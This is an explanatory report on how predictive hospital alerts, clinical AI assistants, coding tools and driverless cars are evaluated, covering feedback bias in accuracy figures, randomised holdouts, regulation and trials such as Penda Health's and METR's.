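Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, used a published hospital model to simulate how treating flagged patients affects a model's measured accuracy. They altered the records so that some flagged patients got extra treatment and some of those avoided the bad outcome. The AUROC dropped as treatment became more common and more effective, though the model had not changed. In a further simulation, the model raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points. The recorded sensitivity was then about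 40% below its true value and the recorded PPV about 65% below, so a true PPV of 20% would have looked like 7%.

Real alerts probably cause much smaller distortions, because the best estimates of their benefit are modest. If alerts prevented 15% of the predicted events, a PPV of 20% would fall only to 17%. A hospital whose PPV has halved should therefore look for a fault in the software before attributing the drop to prevented events.

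Hospital records can also make a sepsis model look more accurate than it is, because the tests and antibiotics that follow a false alarm can cause it to be counted as correct. This error and the opposite error can occur at the same hospital, and nobody can tell from the records alone which is larger.

Retraining a model on recent patients can make matters worse. In the invented example, a retrained model would learn that patients like the 500 have a 12% risk, because that was their rate under treatment. If the alert threshold is a 15% risk, the new version would stop flagging them, staff would stop giving the extra treatment, and the risk would go back to 20%.

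### Predictions that bring about the outcome

A prediction can also lead to care that makes it come true. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with radiotherapy for people with end-stage cancer. A medical centre decides to spare some patients the side effects by treating only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour is growing, and patients with fast-growing tumours have the worst outlook. But these tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the centre withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

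These invented figures show what happens to the model's accuracy. Radiotherapy is assumed to help only the patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Alive at six months, slow-growing tumours | Alive at six months, fast-growing tumours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model: everyone gets radiotherapy | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| After the model: only slow-growing tumours get it | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.70 |

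The AUROC rises even though twenty more people die, because using the model has widened the gap between survivors and non-survivors, making them easier for the model to separate.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUROC stays the same or rises once people use it to choose treatment. They prove that this always happens in a simple setting where doctors used to treat either everyone or no one but now treat only patients with a good predicted outcome, and where the treatment doesn't harm anyone. A high AUROC in earlier tests, including external validation, doesn't rule this out.

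Staff mostly use early-warning models to give extra care to patients with a bad predicted outcome. If nobody got that care before, a fall in the AUROC means that the care helped, and a rise means that it did harm. But if a hospital also uses the scores to cancel overnight checks for low-risk patients, and some of them get worse because of it, their outcomes become more like those of high-risk patients. The AUROC then falls because of harm. To interpret a change in accuracy, a hospital has to know who used to get the treatment and who gets it now. Even then, the interpretation holds only if nothing else about the patients has changed.

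Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, can't show that a model helps patients either. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch can't have been useful for treatment decisions, because either nobody's treatment changed or it changed only for patients to whom it made no difference. Steady calibration in this setting is therefore a sign that the model had no effect on outcomes, though hospitals often take it as reassurance.

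Predictions from hospital deterioration models can be self-fulfilling because of how the predicted event is defined. Many of these models predict transfers to intensive care as well as deaths. If an alert prompts a doctor to transfer a patient who would have recovered on the ward, the alert counts as correct. Likewise, if a high score leads a frail patient to decide against resuscitation, and the patient later dies from a cardiac arrest that doctors might have reversed, the score counts as correct, but the death isn't independent evidence that the model was right.

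*The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* also describes a case in which the prediction doesn't change the outcome. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts death, and the patient would have died even on life support. The patient wasn't harmed, but doctors can't learn from the death whether the prediction was sound, because a patient taken off life support would have died whether or not the prediction was right.

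Retraining can then make the error permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that estimates a 9% chance of survival for a stem-cell transplant patient with failing lungs. The hospital reserves its heart-lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient doesn't get one and dies. After five years of such decisions, a retrained model estimates the chance at zero. The hospital won't find out if the machines have since improved.

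### Running the model silently

A silent run before launch gives the cleanest accuracy figures, because the model's scores can't affect treatment if staff don't see them. Northwell's meta-analysis recommended doing this, and teams at Tufts, Mass General Brigham and MetroHealth did.

A silent run takes time, especially at a small hospital. To measure a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 370 septic patients. The three Tufts hospitals passed that number within three months, but a hospital with five septic patients a week would need almost a year and a half. If the alerts save lives, patients go without that benefit in the meantime.

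The result also goes out of date as patients, treatments and record-keeping change. If an older model is already sending alerts, they can distort a silent run's results by changing patients' care. At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, for example, version 1 of Epic's model would have influenced the care of patients in any silent test of version 2. Above all, a silent run tests only how well the model predicts, not whether the alerts help.

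### Hiding some alerts at random

After launch, a hospital can keep a randomised holdout, a randomly chosen group of patients whose alerts staff don't see. This is the only form of monitoring that measures both the model's true PPV and the benefit of its alerts. In the invented example, if the hospital hides half of the 500 alerts, 50 of the 250 patients with hidden alerts deteriorate, compared with 30 of the 250 with visible alerts. The model's true PPV is the 20% rate in the hidden group, and the benefit of the alerts is the eight-percentage-point difference between the groups.

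Hiding half of the alerts would allow 20 events that visible alerts would have averted. Hiding only 10% would reduce that number to four, but the hospital would have just 50 hidden alerts after six months. If 10 of those patients deteriorated, the confidence interval for the PPV would run from about 11% to 33%, which is too wide to distinguish 20% from 12%. Measuring the PPV to within four percentage points takes about 380 hidden alerts, which means hiding half of the alerts for nine months or a tenth of them for nearly four years.

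Ansari and colleagues call this a "perpetual or recurring randomized controlled trial". It has the same weaknesses as the trials of alerts, including the risk that an alert for one patient affects the care of another. Balcarcel and colleagues note that a formal trial can take several years to plan, run and publish, and by then the model may need recalibrating and testing again. A holdout built into the hospital's software avoids some of that delay because the comparison continues through each update.

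### Varying the threshold at random

A gentler version varies the alert threshold. The software could pick 25, 30 or 35 at random for each patient's stay, instead of always alerting staff at a score of 30. A patient whose score peaks at 50 would always trigger an alert, one who peaks at 32 would trigger it two times in three, and one who peaks at 27 would trigger it one time in three. Researchers would then compare patients in the same narrow range of scores who did and did not trigger an alert.

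This resembles the Stanford study of patients on either side of the threshold, but chance decides who gets an alert, so the researchers don't have to assume that risk rises in a straight line. It also helps the hospital decide where to set the threshold, because it measures whether alerts at 27 do any good.

Some patients who score between 30 and 35 lose an alert they would otherwise have had, and nurses get extra alerts for patients who score between 25 and 30. The hospital also can't learn whether alerts help the patients with the highest scores, because those patients always get one. The hospital is least willing to test alerts on this group, but the alerts may add the least there if staff already know that those patients are in trouble.

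### Retesting on a schedule

The cheapest way to monitor a model is to recalculate its accuracy every few months and after each software change. The feedback problem fully affects the PPV, sensitivity and AUROC. Ansari and colleagues show that it doesn't distort the negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who stay well, as long as the model affects care only through its alerts. Staff got no alert for these patients, so the model can't have changed their treatment. A hospital therefore has reason to worry if missed cases among 9,500 unflagged patients rise from 60 to 100. It can also check whether lab results have stopped arriving or alerts have suddenly increased, since neither check depends on what happens to patients.

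Outcomes can take a long time to observe, so *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests also monitoring one that is known earlier. For example, if a model predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check how well it predicts five-day survival. That would catch a failure sooner, though a model can get worse at one task and not the other.

Ansari and colleagues propose a way to correct the distorted figures. For the PPV, the correction comes down to

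true PPV = recorded PPV + (events averted because of the model ÷ alerts).

In the invented example, that gives 12% + 40/500 = 20%. Nobody can observe the 40 averted events, so the researchers estimate them from the rise in treatment and the effect of treatment. Suppose 300 of the 10,000 patients would have been treated without the model and 500 were treated with it. If treatment prevents an event in one of every five people who get it, treating the additional 200 patients averted 200 ÷ 5 = 40 events. If treatment works for only one in ten, the model averted 20 events, and the true PPV was 16%.

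The correction recovered the true figures in simulations, where the researchers knew how well treatment worked. To tell how accurate its model is, a real hospital must first estimate this from its records, with the same confounding that makes the effect of antibiotic timing so uncertain. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, while early-warning models score each patient repeatedly.

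### The ethics of withholding alerts

Ansari and colleagues warn that once an alert system is part of normal care, patients without alerts may be at risk or get less than a fair share of staff attention. MetroHealth's team stopped withholding its sepsis alerts after five months for a similar reason. Withholding alerts at random is uncomfortable because a nurse may not be told when the system calculates that a patient is probably dying.

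This objection holds only if the alerts help. Nobody knows whether they do for most hospital models, and the Yale kidney trial and the Saudi sepsis trial suggest that alerts can also do harm. When the evidence doesn't favour either group, a hospital can assign patients at random without knowingly giving anyone worse care. Patients whose alerts are hidden still get the care everyone got before the hospital bought the software.

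Hospitals also routinely withhold alerts without ethical debate. The last hospital in Kaiser Permanente's rollout waited more than two years for the program, and choosing the order by lottery would not have denied it to any more people.

The objection to hiding alerts is stronger later on. After two years with alerts, nurses may check quiet patients less often because they trust the software to warn them. A patient whose alert is hidden would then be worse off than one at a hospital that never had the model. A hospital would also find it hard to justify hiding alerts after good trials had shown that they save lives. The best time for a holdout is therefore at launch, when staff still watch patients as they always have. The hospital can tell staff that a missing alert is not a sign that the patient is well, always show alerts for the highest scores, and decide in advance what result would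 end the comparison.

### What the rules ask for

None of the main rules in the US, the EU or the UK requires a trial showing that an early-warning model reduces deaths, though some come closer to requiring one than others.

| | Accuracy | Safety | Benefit to patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| US device clearance (FDA) | Yes | Yes | Must work for its stated purpose, which can be prediction alone |
| US disclosure rule for health records, ending December 28, 2026 | Developer must disclose test results | Developer must disclose known risks | Developer must cite outcome studies, if there are any |
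| EU medical device law | Yes | Yes | Yes, but accurate information can count as the benefit |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| NICE evidence standards (UK, advisory) | Yes | Yes | Yes, for whatever benefits the company claims |

### Which models the FDA treats as devices

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software must meet four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision. It must also let the professional review the basis for its recommendation, so that the professional needn't rely mainly on the software. An alert that gives a score of 34 with no explanation is hard to reconcile with the fourth criterion.

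On January 6, 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) replaced its 2022 guidance on these criteria. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a cut in unnecessary regulation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, note that the agency did not ask for public comment first, which is unusual for changes of this size. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds that many existing policies remain and that there is no fundamental shift towards deregulation.

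Lawyers and consultants differ over what the guidance means for urgent alerts. According to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu*, the FDA removed a passage that counted the urgency of a decision against exemption, which would seem to help makers of sepsis alerts. However, CITI Program, a provider of research training, lists sepsis alerts among the time-critical alarms that the FDA still clearly treats as devices, and Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* says makers of software with "time-critical directives" should expect oversight. The specific example of sepsis alerts is a better guide than the deleted passage, so a company that sells one should assume that it is selling a device.

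The guidance isn't binding, though, and the FDA doesn't always review products that it classes as devices. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model without FDA review, while a competing product with a similar purpose has gone through clearance.

### What cleared products had to show

AgileMD's eCART, the deterioration score that Yale adopted, got a 510(k) clearance, which requires a company to show that its product is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (Churpek, Carey and colleagues, 2025) describes the study behind eCART. The researchers built the model on about 900,000 admissions in Illinois, then tested it on old records from 1.77 million admissions to 21 hospitals in four other states, and on 205,946 new admissions to the same hospitals.

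The model predicts death on the ward or a move to intensive care within 24 hours. On the old records, its AUROC was 0.834, compared with 0.766 for the bedside score NEWS. On the new admissions, the model's AUROC was 0.828. The researchers counted every score separately, which is the stricter method. Sensitivity was 52% and PPV 9% at the lower of two alert thresholds, and 39% and 14% at the higher one.

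This was a far better accuracy test than hospitals had for Epic's first sepsis model. It was large, covered hospitals that supplied none of the training data, and continued on live data. But it did not compare patients with and without alerts, so the evidence behind the clearance covers only prediction. In the live phase, the software also sent its scores back to the hospital record. If staff acted on those scores, the feedback problem could affect the 0.828 figure too.

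The Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI test that the FDA has authorised, has a similar record. In *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores*, Watson and Updike (2026) compared it with six other scores and blood tests in 6,027 patients at seven US hospital sites. Its AUROC for sepsis was 0.82, and the next best was 0.72. The study didn't measure whether patients did better when doctors had the result, and the sepsis guideline panel declined to recommend newer tests of this kind because of this gap.

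In the 2023 preprint of their paper, van Amsterdam and colleagues observe that the FDA's principles for monitoring AI devices after clearance also centre on predictive performance, which can stay high while a model does harm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

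### The end of the US disclosure rule

For models that the FDA doesn't review, the main federal safeguard has been disclosure. ONC, the federal health-IT office, certifies the record software that hospitals use. Since January 2025, developers who supply a predictive tool with certified software have had to give users 31 facts about it, in a list known as a "model card". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists these facts, which include who built and paid for the tool, which patients it is for, what data it was trained on, how the developer tested it and how well it performed. One item is a reference to any study of the tool's effect on outcomes such as deaths or length of stay. Developers could answer that no such study existed, but a hospital would at least have learned that from the card.

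These duties end on December 28, 2026, under a deregulatory rule that ONC finalised in October. The rule also ends a requirement that developers manage the risks of their predictive tools. In January, Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) reported that ONC wanted to remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria. The final rule removed 14, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). ONC kept its plan to end the model cards, although a large majority of the public comments on that point opposed it.

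Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and a federal rule against discrimination. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that ONC estimates the whole package will save $1.55 billion.

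The point about clinicians is probably true, since a nurse on a night shift was never going to read about training data. But the card could help the people deciding whether to buy the tool, set its threshold or switch it off. ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak in the most important case, because the sepsis models built into record software reached hospitals without FDA review. The cards did not prove that a model worked, and an honest card might have contained very little, but they gave basic facts to customers who had earlier depended on documents that outsiders couldn't see.

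### What hospitals can require instead

Hospitals now have to get this information by contract. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 items into purchase agreements, ask for them again with each update, and keep their own records of how often staff override the software. Large hospital groups can insist on these terms, but small rural hospitals have less bargaining power and are already less likely to test models on their own patients.

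A contract could usefully cover more than the old cards did. The hospital might ask for time-stamped copies of every score, so that researchers can check whether the model's warnings came before or after doctors recognized the problem. It might also ask for the right to publish its own test results, notice before the vendor changes the model, and a switch that hides a random share of alerts. Without that switch, a hospital that wants a holdout has to build one itself.

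### Europe and the UK

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is a device, and an outside body must assess most of it before sale. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation that covers safety, performance and clinical benefit. The regulation's definition of clinical benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis, and under official EU guidance on software, the benefit may lie in giving accurate medical information, since the final outcome depends on what doctors do next. A company can therefore satisfy the rule with a good accuracy study, without proving that patients do better. The regulation also requires makers to keep collecting data after sale.

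The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI devices that need an outside assessment, which would include most early-warning models. Developers must manage risks, use suitable data, state the model's accuracy in its instructions, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it in use. These duties were originally due to start in August 2027 for such devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the date to August 2028. The duties concern accuracy, safety and people's rights, and don't require developers to show that patients live longer.

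The UK's most relevant document on benefit is the evidence standards framework for digital health products, which is advisory. It is published by NICE, which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on treatments and technologies, and was extended to AI in 2022. Software that helps staff spot early signs of illness falls into its most demanding tier. Under the framework, the company should provide evidence that the product is effective enough to support the claimed benefits, and real-world evidence that the NHS can get those benefits. The company should also agree on a plan for tracking performance over time.

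Tying the evidence to the claim is sensible, because a company that promises fewer deaths then needs data on deaths. But a company can avoid that requirement by promising only "earlier identification of patients at risk", which it can support with accuracy figures, and the buyer may assume that patients will also have better outcomes. Local NHS buyers can also choose products that do not meet the framework.

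### What the reporting guidelines add

Researchers and journals have their own checklists for studies of medical AI. These checklists specify what a paper has to describe but don't set a standard for how good the result must be.

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that build or test a prediction model. Its 27 items include who the patients were, how the researchers defined the outcome and what they did about missing data. Wong and colleagues followed it in their test of Epic's second model.
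- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small-scale use of a system in live care. It asks how staff used the system, where it or they made errors, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.
- CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomised trials, such as the exact version of the software, how its output fed into decisions, and an analysis of its mistakes.

Readers need these details to interpret the studies of early-warning models. The MetroHealth result makes sense only if they know that the alert also went to a pharmacist, and the trial of a model that later changed may provide little evidence about the version on sale. However, Balcarcel and colleagues point out that TRIPOD+AI doesn't require researchers to report how a model's predictions, and the treatment that follows, might affect its measured accuracy. A paper can therefore satisfy every item and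 still report a PPV of 12% for a model whose true PPV is 20%.

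## Benefit claims for chatbots, coding tools and driverless cars

Studies of whether newer AI systems bring benefits use much the same designs as studies of hospital alerts. Researchers have randomly assigned health workers in Kenya to use an AI assistant, tested coding tools in trials and difference-in-differences studies, and compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same cities. The evidence of benefit is strongest for the cars, even though only they lack a randomised trial. The difference in crashes is too large for the likely biases to explain, and the studies directly measure the outcome people care about, injury crashes.

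### Fewer errors on paper in Nairobi

Penda Health runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see a clinical officer rather than a doctor. Clinical officers have three years of training and a year's internship. Penda's AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to check the officer's notes at each stage of a visit. Unlike a chatbot, it runs without the officer having to ask it anything. It shows a green tick if it has no concerns, a yellow bell if it has optional advice, and a red pop-up if it has a serious concern, which the officer must acknowledge before continuing.

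*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study that Penda and OpenAI ran together and OpenAI paid for. In early 2025, at each of 15 clinics, Penda randomly gave about half the clinical officers access to the tool. For the rest, the software generated the same alerts but hid them. The study covered almost 40,000 visits to 106 officers.

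A panel of 108 doctors then rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits on a five-point scale, where a 1 or 2 counted as an error. The doctors didn't know which officers had the tool, or that the study was about AI. Officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%), which is one fewer treatment error in every 14 visits.

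These figures come from the last seven weeks of the study. In the first month, treatment errors fell by 4%, which chance could explain. Penda then began coaching the officers and showing them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. In the other group, where the alerts were hidden, it stayed at about 40%. The 13% reduction therefore measures the combined effect of the software and the coaching.

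The doctors judged the officers' notes without seeing the patients. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If two officers examine a child's ears and only one writes it down, that officer's care will look more thorough. When OpenAI's own models rated the records in place of the doctors, the measured reduction in treatment errors was 19–22%. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because officers with the tool had already been revising their notes in response to a language model.

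Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visits, but only about 40% answered. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they weren't feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a poor measure, because patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek it than those who weren't (7.9% against 12.3%). They may have been pleased to get the medicine.

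### What happened to patients in the follow-up trial

A larger team then ran a trial designed around patients' outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the study.

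The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family doctors decided which cases counted, without knowing which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with AI (0.55 to 1.08). The adjusted result favours AI although the raw failure rate was slightly higher with it, probably because the two groups were spread differently across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw comparison makes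 AI look worse than it is. The estimate favoured AI within 14 of the 16 clinics.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, but not a smaller benefit. The best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. The first study found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If both estimates are right, only about one in 14 of the avoided errors would have led to a treatment failure. That is plausible because many people who visit a clinic with a cough or a fever recover whatever the officer prescribes.

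Experts again rated the AI group's records more highly, with about 1.7 times the odds of containing an appropriate diagnosis or treatment plan. But officers with AI were no more likely to use antibiotics correctly or to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Although some of these comparisons involved few patients, together they suggest that the tool improved the notes more than the care. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient, more than the $0.04 the model cost to run.

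The University of Birmingham, which helped run the trial, headlined its announcement *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* and reported the result for patients below the headline. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard an unusual sound in a baby's chest and thinks she would have missed a heart defect without AI Consult's help. One case can't establish that the tool made the difference, but a trial of this size could overlook a rare benefit of this kind. Agweyu's team estimates that detecting a modest change in hospital admissions and deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

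### When developers won't work without AI

After the first Nairobi study, Korom told TIME that Penda "probably wouldn't want our clinicians to be completely without this". Many programmers also don't want to be without their coding tools, which has made the tools harder to test.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran a randomised trial of coding tools in early 2025. According to the trial's abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. A random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Those tools are now long out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

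METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for new recruits (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to join because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

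Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI would save one hour on each of six tasks and eight hours on each of the other four. She submits only the six to the trial because she doesn't want to do the others without AI. The trial would measure a saving of 10%, but AI would save her 38% of her time across all ten. A reanalysis of METR's data by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, also suggests that AI saves more time on the tasks developers expect it to help with most. It estimates a 6% speed-up overall, and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially.

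Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's own impressions. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had increased the value and speed of their work. *METR’s latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports median answers of 1.4 to 2 times as much value and three times the speed. Speed can increase more than value because someone who uses AI to build a dashboard in an hour instead of a week may not have considered it worth a week's work.

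A newer study design gives every participant AI. Nobody has to work without it, so fewer people have a reason to refuse to take part. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But this figure compares a newer model with an older one on a single task, so we can't use it to estimate the benefit of AI over no AI.

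METR has also tried to measure AI's effect on a whole company. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the pace on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and is 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. This is essentially a before-after comparison, and outsiders can't check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

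### From code written to software used

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and found that the company reached its goal in the tenth month.

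This difference-in-differences study compared developers whose AI use changed with colleagues whose use didn't change in the same months. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and kept rising with further use. With strict controls for calendar month, the gain at the developers' actual levels of use was about 50%, so AI may not account for all of the doubling. Developers also chose when to start, and the early adopters were already far more productive than their colleagues and may have been improving faster anyway.

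The added pull requests were larger than before, which suggests that developers were not splitting their work into smaller ones to meet the target. The main burden fell on reviewers, who each handled about twice as many requests and increasingly approved them without comment. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is reassuring, but developers only reverse a change if somebody notices a fault, and people were examining the code less closely.

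A merged pull request is still only a step towards software that people use. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and followed the gains further. These are their results as reported for MIT Sloan by Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

| What the researchers measured | Change with AI |
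|---|---|
| Coding activity, with autocomplete tools | +40% |
| Coding activity, adding agents that work alongside the developer | +140% |
| Coding activity, adding agents that work on their own | +180% |
| Projects | +50% |
| Software releases | +30% |
| App downloads | No rise to match the increase in new apps |

Comparing 180% with 30% somewhat exaggerates how much of the gain is lost. The researchers did not estimate how agents that work on their own affect releases, because those agents can't release software. It is therefore fairer to compare the 30% with 140%.

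A gap of this size can arise even if the AI-written code is good. Suppose developers spend four days of a ten-day release writing code and six reviewing it, testing it and deciding what to build. A 140% increase in coding speed cuts the four days to 1.7 and the whole release to 7.7, so the team can ship 30% more. Even if coding took no time at all, the team could ship only 67% more unless the other steps also got faster.

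Chen and Stratton (2026) found a similar pattern in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a difference-in-differences study of 718 firms. AI raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully translate into more software output. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers instead approved more changes without comment. A firm that cannot expand its review capacity has to accept either slower releases or less human review.

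Faster coding may still be valuable if developers use the time saved for something else. But a company that reports only code written or pull requests merged is reporting a process measure, like a hospital that reports faster antibiotic treatment but not whether fewer patients died.

### Comparing crashes on the same streets

Waymo, a sister company of Google, runs a driverless taxi service in several US cities. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo publishes comparisons between its cars and human drivers that count every crash, regardless of fault.

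| Vehicles in crashes, per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The human benchmark comes from police crash reports and state records of miles driven, the method used in the peer-reviewed *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). It covers only passenger vehicles on non-freeway roads in the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's researchers also give more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. The benchmark depends heavily on location, with 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix.

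Per-mile figures for driver-assistance systems often lack this matching. These systems steer and brake while a human driver supervises. For years, Tesla published the number of miles driven per crash with its Autopilot system on, alongside a US average for all driving. But people use such systems mainly on motorways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than in cities. In this invented example, the system has no effect on safety:

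| | Motorway: 0.5 crashes per million miles | City: 3 crashes per million miles | Overall rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 45 crashes in 90 million miles | 30 crashes in 10 million miles | 0.75 |
| All driving | 15 crashes in 30 million miles | 210 crashes in 70 million miles | 2.25 |

The system appears to prevent two-thirds of crashes, but this is the same error as in the hypothetical hospital where doctors mostly answered alerts for the easier cases. Matching by road type would remove this error, but not the bias from drivers switching the system off when traffic gets difficult. A driverless car can't leave the difficult miles to a human driver in this way.

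### How far to trust Waymo's figures

Waymo produces the comparison itself, which is a reason to look for errors in its favour. But the crash counts come from reports that it must file with the federal road safety regulator, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation. The human benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for bias alone to explain the 82% reduction in injury crashes.

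Bias could come from an adjustment for injury crashes that people never report to the police, which Waymo estimates at 32% of the total. Without the adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. The benchmark also includes drunk drivers and old cars, and isn't matched by time of day. Newer cars explain little of the difference. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that injury claims were 92% lower than for human-driven vehicles in general and 90% lower than for recent models.

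The 95% reduction in serious injuries is less certain than it looks, because it is based on about three Waymo crashes against an expected 58. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it obtains the police report. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would be 90%. Waymo's cars have still driven too few miles for a separate comparison of deaths, and the figures don't apply to driving on freeways or in snow.

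The choice of outcome also changes the result. In an early study of 7.14 million miles, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo found 85% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark, but police-reported crashes of all kinds were lower by only about half. The reduction also varies by crash type. In the latest data, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

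The number of crashes Waymo has prevented depends on how much human driving its cars replace, as well as on their crash rate per mile. When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they were preventing one serious-injury crash about every eight days. The estimate assumes that each Waymo mile replaces a mile driven by an average human. But some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus or stayed at home, and the cars also drive empty between trips.

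If every mile replaces a human-driven one, the cars prevent about 3.1 injury crashes per million miles. If only half do, that falls to 1.2. The cars would still reduce injury crashes overall as long as more than about 18% of their miles replaced human driving.

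## How much evidence a claim of benefit should need in a deployment decision

Waymo's figures would still show a large fall in injury crashes after a generous allowance for bias. Most claims of benefit don't have that much margin. If a hospital alert appears to cut deaths by 17%, ordinary biases could explain the whole reduction, but someone still has to decide whether to switch the alert on. The usual justification for switching it on is that the benefits outweigh the risks.

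### The argument, premise by premise

Spelled out for a hospital alert, the argument runs as follows:

1. Patients do better with the system than they would without it, by some amount.
2. The system also does some harm.
3. The benefit is larger than the harm.
4. No other available option, such as hiring more nurses or waiting for a trial, would do better.
5. The hospital should choose the option with the best balance of benefit and harm.
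6. So the hospital should deploy the system.

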